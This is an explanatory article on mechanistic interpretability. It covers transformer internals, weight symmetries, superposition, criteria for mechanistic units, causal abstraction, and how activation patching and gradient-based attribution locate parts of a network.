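# Locating mechanistic units inside trained neural networks

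## What parts does a trained network have, and what does it mean to give one a location?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its designers choose the order of the arithmetic operations, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in many small steps until the program does well on its training examples. Nobody decides what any one number is for, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find parts of the trained network that each do an identifiable job, and to say where each part is. Most of them now study transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar AI assistants.

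### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. A table first gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each token position then has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every later step adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers exchange information. Each running vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

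The layers form a stack, 96 deep in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Both take in the stream, compute an update and add it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a plain sum. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the stream after layer ℓ is

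h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and every other term is the update from one block. The sum lets a researcher ask what a single block contributed, although later updates do depend on earlier ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. A head moves information from some token positions to others. For each position, it computes an attention pattern, a set of fractions that add up to one, over that position and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. In the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, choosing the source and determining what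 to move are separable functions. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. Each head works with short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long.

The MLP block moves nothing between positions. It processes the vector at each position separately, by the formula

update = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ expands the stream vector h into a longer list, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each number separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W₂ brings the list back to the length of h. A neuron is one number in the longer list, taken after σ and before W₂. Many current models use variants such as gated MLPs, where each neuron is a product of two numbers, and mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many MLPs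 but run only a few for any given token.

A network's weights are the numbers that training has set, such as the entries of W₁ and W₂, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text, and they change from one token to the next. A neuron's weights are a row of W₁ and a column of W₂, and its activation is the value it takes at each token.

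Chris Olah's informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) compares understanding a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Someone with only the binary file can see the instructions and the changing contents of memory, but not the variable names. They must work out which stretches of memory hold each variable and what it represents. In a network, the weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the memory. One cannot interpret a weight that links two activations without knowing what the activations represent, just as one cannot interpret y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Olah therefore sees the central problem as breaking the activations into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. Checking the network's response to every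 possible input is infeasible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

### An address in the computation

In this field, a location is an address within the network's structure, such as layer 12, head 3, or layer 12, neuron 700. The address stays the same wherever the model physically runs, even if a company runs hundreds of copies on different machines or splits one layer across several processors. Even in a single computer, the memory layout is chosen more for speed than to reflect the network's structure. For example, the usual code for an attention block stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this matrix can be cut into blocks, one per head, and the output written as a sum with one term for each head, with exactly the same result. The single multiplication is more efficient, but a person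 trying to understand the model needs the sum because it separates each head's contribution.

The same weights also run at every token position, so in a text of a thousand tokens, neuron 700 of layer 12 has one set of weights but a thousand activations. For some purposes, a neuron's location must therefore include the token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same neuron at two positions as two nodes when mapping which parts of a model contribute to an answer. A claim that a neuron "detects plural subjects" is about its weights, while a claim that it supplied the plural at the fourth word of a sentence is about one activation.

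### Which addresses carry meaning

The layer number carries some meaning, since layer 12 can use what layer 11 has added to the stream and the reverse is impossible. The neuron's number within the layer carries none. Write the output of an MLP block, apart from the constant b₂, as a sum over its neurons,

a₁σ(w₁·h + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·h + b₂) + …,

where, for each neuron, w holds its input weights, b (here a single number) its offset and a its output weights. Now exchange neurons 5 and 900, moving all their weights with them. The terms of the sum appear in a different order and the total is the same. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) adds that each MLP in a transformer allows such reordering independently of the others. So neuron 5 has no special relation to neuron 6, unlike a cell and its neighbour in living tissue, and the fifth neuron of one trained model has no reason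 to resemble the fifth neuron of another. What identifies a neuron is its weights. The index is a label for finding them in one particular file.

The outputs of attention heads are also summed, so the numbering of heads within a layer is just as arbitrary. The coordinates inside a head are even less fixed. *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that applying any invertible matrix to a head's queries leaves the attention pattern unchanged if the keys are transformed to compensate. A head is therefore a natural part of the network in a way that a single coordinate of its query vector is not.

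Reordering is the mildest of these changes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with a single hidden layer and catalogued other ways to change the weights without changing the function. One can split a neuron into duplicates that together have the same effect, add a group of neurons whose effects cancel, or, with ReLU, double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. When a network has more neurons than it needs, two versions can compute exactly the same function yet differ so much internally that the pattern of similarities among one version's responses to different inputs is nearly uncorrelated with the other's. Identifying a network's parts therefore requires examining the particular network that training produced, because the function it computes does not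 determine them.

Unlike the neurons, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. Suppose Q is a rotation of the whole d-dimensional space, and we replace every stream vector x with Qx. Blocks take in the stream through a matrix W_in and add to it through a matrix W_out, so we also change these matrices to W_inQᵀ and QW_out. Since QᵀQ is the identity, each block that takes in the stream receives W_inQᵀQx = W_inx, as before. Each update to the stream is rotated by Q, just like the stream itself. The model therefore makes the same predictions, even though the stream's coordinates now hold different numbers.

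*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply to the stream before each block, complicates rotation. One common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Those scales must move into the neighbouring weight matrices before the rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) solved this by converting LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm ones before rotating them.

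Without such preparation, the stream's coordinates can be changed in fewer ways. According to Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, one can generally reorder the coordinates of an untouched RMSNorm model and flip their signs independently without changing what the model computes. In a LayerNorm model, one can reorder the coordinates and at most flip all their signs together. Permitted changes to seven models moved their output scores by at most about 0.0001, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved them by 105.8. Even with these limits, a published list of important coordinates may not carry over to another model, because coordinate 17 of one model can be the negative of coordinate 203 in another that computes the same thing.

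In the hidden layer of an MLP, adjusting the surrounding matrices can't compensate for a general rotation, because σ acts on each axis separately. For example, ReLU turns the neuron values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees anticlockwise, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for these axes, arguing that it makes sense to ask whether an axis is interpretable only if something distinguishes it from other directions. They also warn that a privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

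The coordinates of the residual stream are not quite meaningless in trained models, although this reasoning implies they should be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter model with a form of normalisation that has no preferred axes. Rotating the model changed its error by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts, so the rotation argument holds in practice. Yet in their standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which would not happen if training had picked directions at random. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they suspected Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the correction to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains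 that if you rotate a network's weights, train it and rotate back, plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam ends at a different one.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied how much the residual stream's axes matter in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the coordinate in another that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap appeared in all 12 pairs, and in a separate comparison of models at successive stages of training, it grew from almost nothing. But the best rotation they could find matched far better than the models' own axes did. A residual-stream coordinate is thus slightly more than an arbitrary label, but a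 poor candidate for a part with its own function.

### Directions, features and superposition

If single coordinates are not suitable units, the alternative is a direction, which is a fixed combination of coordinates. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually picture it as a direction, with its strength given by how far the activation vector extends in that direction. This definition is loose, as Olah admits. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "car or cat" would qualify as much as "car" does. Restricting features to properties people can name would exclude any that the network represents but people have no concept for. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives one working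 definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

Two neurons are enough to show how features and neurons can fail to match. Suppose a layer represents two features, "the text is French" with strength a and "the text is about sport" with strength b. Feature a lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees to both axes, and b lies at right angles to it, along (1, −1)/√2. The neurons then have the values

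neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

(Neuron 2 can go below zero, as neurons in gated MLPs do.) The texts with the highest values of neuron 1 will be French texts and sports reports, which have no evident connection. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour tied to each of those things. The two features in this layer are still separate, but they don't line up with individual neurons. Adding the two neurons and dividing by √2 returns a exactly, and doing the same with their difference returns b.

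Now add a third feature, "the text contains a date", with strength c, along the direction (−1, 0). Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Measuring the activation vector along each feature's direction now gives

- a − c/√2 for the first,
- b − c/√2 for the second,
- c − (a + b)/√2 for the third.

When only one feature is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are zero or negative. A ReLU in the next layer sets the negative readings to zero, so any of the three features can pass through the two-number bottleneck intact when it appears alone. When a and c are both 1, each reads 0.29 instead of 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* attributes this loss to interference. If French texts with dates are rare, the network gains more from the extra feature than it loses.

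This arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small ReLU networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were rare, it represented more of them at overlapping angles. Large models have much more room, since a space of thousands of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes, but they also have more features to represent. According to the 2021 framework paper, the stream at layer 25 of a 50-layer model has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions.

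The two-feature layer and the three-feature layer look alike to someone inspecting neurons one by one, but they need different remedies. A 45-degree rotation gives each of the two features its own axis. Three features cannot each have their own axis in two dimensions, so a researcher must instead find more directions than there are neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to tell which case holds in a real model, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Researchers also dispute how many of those models' neurons are polysemantic.

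## What must a part satisfy to count as a mechanistic unit?

A researcher who calls part of a chatbot its "refusal unit" may mean that the part affects whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests, that it has no other function, or that it is a single thing rather than a convenient grouping of several. These claims are independent. A whole layer affects refusal, because everything the model computes passes through it, but it also affects every other behaviour. A direction may become active only on harmful requests and still have no influence on the reply. Two unrelated neurons may both affect refusal, but switching them off together doesn't make them one unit.

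### Evidence for each claim

To find out whether a part matters, researchers have to change it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses refusal as an example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal, but something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they do affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Refusal may still arise in other places too, and the effect may not be the same on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

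Researchers also can't infer what a part does just from the effect of intervening on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing upset downstream circuits, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to the region's own function. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model (remove its output or replace it with a neutral value), later parts of the model can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which operation they think a part performs, and to predict which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same.

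To show that a part has only one job, one must look for other jobs and find none. A common method is to have a language model describe the texts that activate a unit most strongly, then test whether the description predicts the unit's activity on new texts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test texts will probably mention neither, so it will not test the description "Socrates". Whether a unit has only one job also depends on how finely one divides concepts. A unit for ancient philosophers has one job if they count as a single concept, but dozens if each philosopher counts separately.

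Establishing whether a part is a single thing is harder, because it requires comparing different ways of dividing the network. Much of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not break down further. They found that the dictionaries were incomplete, and that entries in a large one often broke down into combinations of entries from a smaller one.

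Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they proved that if activations are sums of a few features, and the inputs cover the possible combinations richly enough, then the dictionary is essentially fixed. No other exact dictionary uses fewer active entries per input, and any with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many active ones. They give the example of someone who has always seen trees beside sidewalks and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, that person also needs a word for the absence of a sidewalk, so it is simpler to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

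They then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all five larger sizes. An arbitrary grouping would be unlikely to reappear across so many sizes. But the theorem assumes that such features exist, and the other 30% did not reappear in all five. A stable feature may also have no effect on what a model does.

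### What makes something part of a mechanism

Philosophers of science who have faced the same questions about living things describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists discover mechanisms, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies their account to neural networks (XAI stands for explainable AI). Decomposition divides a system either by function, into operations that together produce the behaviour, or by structure, into physical components. Localisation then matches the operations to the components. A flow chart of how a model might answer a question is only a functional decomposition until someone finds parts of the model that carry out the steps.

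This strategy works best on systems that can be separated fairly cleanly into parts, which Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) takes its definition from Simon's later work, in which each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. In a building with thick inner walls, for example, the temperature evens out quickly within each room and slowly between rooms. Simon, Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposability as a matter of degree, ranging from aggregates that separate fully to integrated systems that do not separate at all. A trained network could lie anywhere on that range.

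Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains, the component must be part of the larger system, and intervening on either one must be able to change the other. In a language model, ablating a head should change the behaviour, and prompts that elicit the behaviour should change the head's activity. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that the theory of ideal interventions requires manipulating the whole and the part independently, which nobody can do. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) responds by recasting the test as matched experiments at the two levels, and by proposing that something is a component because it lies on the causal path through the mechanism. That version suits neural networks, where the path from prompt to output is fully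 known. However, it tests only whether a part matters, and a whole layer passes it for nearly any behaviour.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one correct division. Biologists explain the same animal through organs, cells and molecules. The firing of a nerve cell is a simple activity at one level, but a mechanism of ion channels produces it at the level below. By this reasoning, a feature that splits into finer ones in a larger dictionary need not be a sign of failure. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A grouping can still fail this test, for example by predicting badly. Their view is also compatible with the recurring features that Peng and colleagues found, because some ways of dividing a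 network at a given level can be better than others.

### Choosing a unit for a purpose

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, gives criteria for comparing candidate units. By these criteria, a good unit involves as little of the network as possible (sparsity), explains the widest range of data (generality), explains little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity) and accurately reflects the original model (faithfulness). Treating the entire network as one unit would satisfy generality and faithfulness perfectly but explain nothing. Researchers routinely measure faithfulness, but they seldom test whether a part has only one job, because they assume that a small and faithful set of parts will also be selective.

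The best trade-off depends on the goal. If researchers want to explain a behaviour, the units must also be understandable to people, which is the hardest property to quantify. If they already have a hypothesis about how the model works, the hypothesis supplies the units' meaning, and the main test is whether interventions have the effects it predicts. If they only want to edit the model, they may not need to understand the unit at all. A full layer can be good enough if the edit generalizes to new inputs and has few side effects.

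Mueller and colleagues also distinguish native units, which are already part of the architecture, from learned ones, which researchers find by training an additional model such as a sparse autoencoder. Native units are faithful by definition, but a learned unit may reflect a concept that the extra training introduced and the original model never had. Coarse units are easy to search because there are few of them. If a model has L layers with d activations each, there are L layers to test and about L × d neurons (the survey counts any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron), but around 2^(L×d) sets of neurons and infinitely many directions. The table summarizes the survey's assessments and fills any gaps using its general rule that coarser units are more general and less sparse.

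| Candidate unit | Sparsity | Selectivity | Generality | Faithfulness | Human understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer or block (native) | low | low | high | by definition | low |
| Attention head (native) | medium | low | medium | by definition | low |
| Single neuron (native) | high | often low | low | by definition | often low |
| Set of neurons (native) | medium | often low | medium | by definition | sometimes better than one neuron |
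| Learned subspace of several dimensions | medium | higher | medium | at risk | higher |
| Learned direction, such as a sparse autoencoder feature | high | high | may suffer | at risk | high |

This list omits pieces of the weights, a newer kind of learned unit. Researchers who work on them have set out four requirements of their own.

These criteria rate units one at a time, whereas Zhang and Wang set conditions for a whole collection. Every concept should have a unit, no two units should duplicate each other, each unit should represent one concept, none should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any input. The size of the collection therefore matters, because too few units leave some concepts missing or sharing a unit, while too many leave some units idle or redundant. Zhang and Wang regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also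 depends on what later layers do with a unit.

### Matching parts to the steps of an algorithm

A more demanding approach, causal abstraction, tests many parts together. A researcher proposes an algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers yes if they have the same value.

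In their hand-built network, the inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄, here each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four neurons,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

and later neurons combine their values into an answer. When x₁ equals x₂, the two neurons on the left are both zero, and otherwise one of them is positive. B₁ therefore corresponds to that pair of neurons. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) would not do alone, since it is zero for the mismatched inputs (0, 1) as well as for matching ones.

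To test the assignment, researchers run the network on (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches and the answer is no. They then give the two neurons the values those neurons would have if the first pair were (1, 0). In the algorithm, this changes B₁ from "match" to "mismatch", so both pairs now mismatch and the answer becomes yes. The network's answer also becomes yes. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score an assignment by the share of swaps that have the predicted result.

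*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where each variable is located. A constructive abstraction supplies the locations by dividing the network into non-overlapping groups and assigning one group to each variable. Trained networks rarely divide so neatly. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, no grouping of neurons fitted a network trained on the two-pairs task, but a grouping did fit after the researchers rotated a hidden layer's activation space. A variable's location was then a set of directions within that layer.

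### When any network fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows transformations other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation of the activations is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to any output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, because the activations still identify the input, the transformation can compute the algorithm's variables itself and then supply activations that make the later layers give the required answer. A perfect score may therefore reflect the transformation more than the network.

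Sutter and colleagues also trained such transformations on a small network that had learned the two-pairs task. Linear transformations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which made the variables appear to be located early in the network. A flexible nonlinear transformation scored almost perfectly in every layer, so its scores did not favor the early layers. It even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

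A repeat of the experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear transformations matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, although untrained models cannot do the task. The match score was low, however, when the test sentences contained names absent from the transformation's training data.

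Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the match in principle lets a researcher control the network's output. But they want an explanation to predict behaviour on untried inputs. A child who uses the obvious algorithm to solve the two-pairs task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. A transformation fitted to one set of inputs doesn't support such a prediction about a network. They therefore allow only transformations that generalise, which in practice has often meant linear ones.

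In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the activation vectors of seven large language models with a single, tightly restricted equation. It pairs each item with its role (such as "doctor" with "subject") and adds up the pairs. The models' behaviour changed little when the equation's vectors replaced their own. The equation also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject, when it had been fitted only to sentences where the word had other roles. Each pair is a pattern spread across an activation vector, and no neuron or attention head is dedicated to it.

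Researchers who restrict the transformations concede that interventions alone cannot locate a unit. They must also assume something about how the network encodes information, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right assumption to vary between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a transformation's accuracy against its complexity. Even linear transformations sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, which suggests they too can supply an ability the network lacks. Agreeing on the algorithm would not settle where a unit is either, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can have more than one valid alignment.

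## How do researchers locate a candidate unit and test it?

Researchers usually begin by picking a kind of part, such as attention heads or neurons, and then compare how much each one affects a chosen behaviour. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for locating parts into six families. In three of them, researchers only observe the model. They rank parts by the size of their activations or weights, train a classifier to predict some property from the activations, or convert an activation directly into scores for possible next tokens. These methods take little compute and help researchers decide which parts to examine further. In the other three families, researchers measure or estimate what happens when a part changes.

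### A behaviour, a score and pairs of prompts

The behaviour has to be narrow enough to score automatically. A common choice is subject-verb agreement, where a model that has received "The parents" should prefer "are" to "is". Researchers call the model's next-token scores logits, and their usual measure is

logit difference = logit of the correct answer − logit of the wrong answer.

At a logit difference of 4.0, the model gives "are" about 55 times the probability of "is". Anything that raises both verbs' logits equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next, cancels out. The logit difference also registers partial effects, whereas accuracy changes only when the wrong verb overtakes the right one. But it has no upper limit, which has complicated comparisons between methods.

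The researcher next chooses a pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The choice of pair determines which parts of the network the researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates parts that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates parts that deal with the language. A pair cannot reveal parts that respond identically to both prompts, so swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will not locate parts that recognise political leaders in general. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small differences between the paired prompts for exploring, and a wider range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

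Some researchers suggest starting with coarse parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, then testing individual heads or neurons wherever a coarse part has an effect.

### Activation patching in two directions

To measure a part's effect, researchers first run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then run one of the prompts again, overwrite the part's activation with the value saved from the other prompt, and let everything later in the network recompute. This is activation patching. In the notation of Mueller and colleagues, slightly simplified, the part's indirect effect on a score m is

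indirect effect = m(part keeps its own value v) − m(part set to another value v′),

with the same prompt in both terms. It is "indirect" because it concerns the prompt's influence on the answer by way of that part.

Here is an invented example. The clean prompt is "The parents" and the corrupted one is "The parent", and the score is always the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The model scores 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. A researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but gives one attention head the output it had on the clean prompt, and the score rises to 2.5. Patching the head has recovered

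(2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70%

of the gap. Restoring a part like this tests sufficiency: whether its clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back. The opposite experiment runs the clean prompt and gives the head its corrupted output. It tests necessity, or whether the model needs the head's clean value to keep the behaviour. Suppose the score then falls only from 4.0 to 3.0, a loss of 20%. (Papers often call restoring "denoising" and corrupting "noising".)

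Both figures can be correct. If either of two heads can supply the information that the subject is plural, restoring one of them helps a lot, but corrupting one does little because the other still works. If a later part of the network needs both heads, corrupting either one does damage, and restoring only one does not help. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two arrangements to OR and AND gates in an electronic circuit.

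Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact account of the gap between the two directions. The effect of corrupting a part equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. To compute it, take the clean score, subtract the two patched scores and add the corrupted score. In the invented example,

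interaction = 4.0 − 2.5 − 3.0 + (−1.0) = −2.5,

and the effect of corrupting the head, 1.0, is indeed 3.5 − 2.5. The interaction is small when the two prompts barely differ, or when the later layers act almost linearly between them. Where prompts differed by a single word, singular or plural, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10, for a task in GPT-2 XL where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. A paper that reports only one direction may therefore be naming different heads from those that the other direction would have picked out.

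Restoring parts one at a time can also miss parts that the circuit needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", since its clean value already includes the effect of the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the corrupted prompt still has some other word in place of "Peace". Corrupting parts one at a time finds the head, the neuron and both words.

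### What to put in a part's place

Researchers who ablate a part must choose a replacement for its activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of texts, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another prompt, as in the corrupting experiment above.

These choices can give different results. A neuron might have an activation of 11 after plural subjects, 9 after singular ones and 10 on average. On "The parents", zero ablation would lower it by 11, mean ablation by 1 and resampling from a singular prompt by 2. Zero ablation mostly removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on for every sentence, so any damage may have little to do with plurals. Mean ablation removes the evidence about whether the subject is plural, while resampling replaces it with evidence for the singular and so changes the answer more. If the activation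 were 10 on every text, zero ablation could still break the model, but the other two would have no effect.

Mueller and colleagues treat these as distinct operations that uncover different kinds of parts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer paired prompts, which let researchers control what changes and usually keep activations closer to values the model normally produces. Some earlier experiments corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its starting vectors, but a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption method and score could change how results are interpreted. It recommended replacing key words with similar ones, and reported tentative evidence that some other corruption methods make models behave abnormally.

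### Faster estimates from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part on every pair of prompts. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), testing all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task. At the same rate, testing the model's neurons, of which there are about 459,000, would take about a month.

The backward pass, a calculation that training already relies on, gives the slope of a score with respect to every activation at once. Attribution patching uses it to estimate

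effect of a part ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope of the score at the clean activation.

The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as the activation moves between the two values. Otherwise it can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a later step caps a neuron's contribution at 1, and the neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the contribution from 1 to 0. But a small change in activation above the cap makes no difference, so the slope at 3 is zero and so is the estimate.

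Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two activations. In this example, with ten points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0, the slope is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. This takes ten backward passes instead of one.

RelP needs only one. It makes the calculation close to linear by holding three things fixed at their values for the text in question: the divisor in each normalisation step, the factor by which σ scales each neuron, and the attention patterns. Where a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the slope to avoid counting the same contribution twice. Arora and colleagues found that RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all their comparisons, although they evaluated the selected parts on the unmodified model. Because RelP holds attention patterns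 fixed, it gives a part no credit for changing where later heads take their information from.

Errors in gradient scores vary by component type. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared rankings on several tasks and found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the stronger methods about MLP blocks, but not about attention heads. Gradient scores are most useful for making a shortlist, which researchers can then check with exact patching.

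### Searching for connections

A list of important parts does not show how they work together. When researchers patch head A, every later part can respond, so they cannot tell from ordinary patching whether A's effect on the answer passes through head B or bypasses it. In path patching, only one chosen receiving part gets the altered value, and all the others get the original. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect if A affects the answer directly and B merely amplifies the signal, but changes nothing if A acts only through B.

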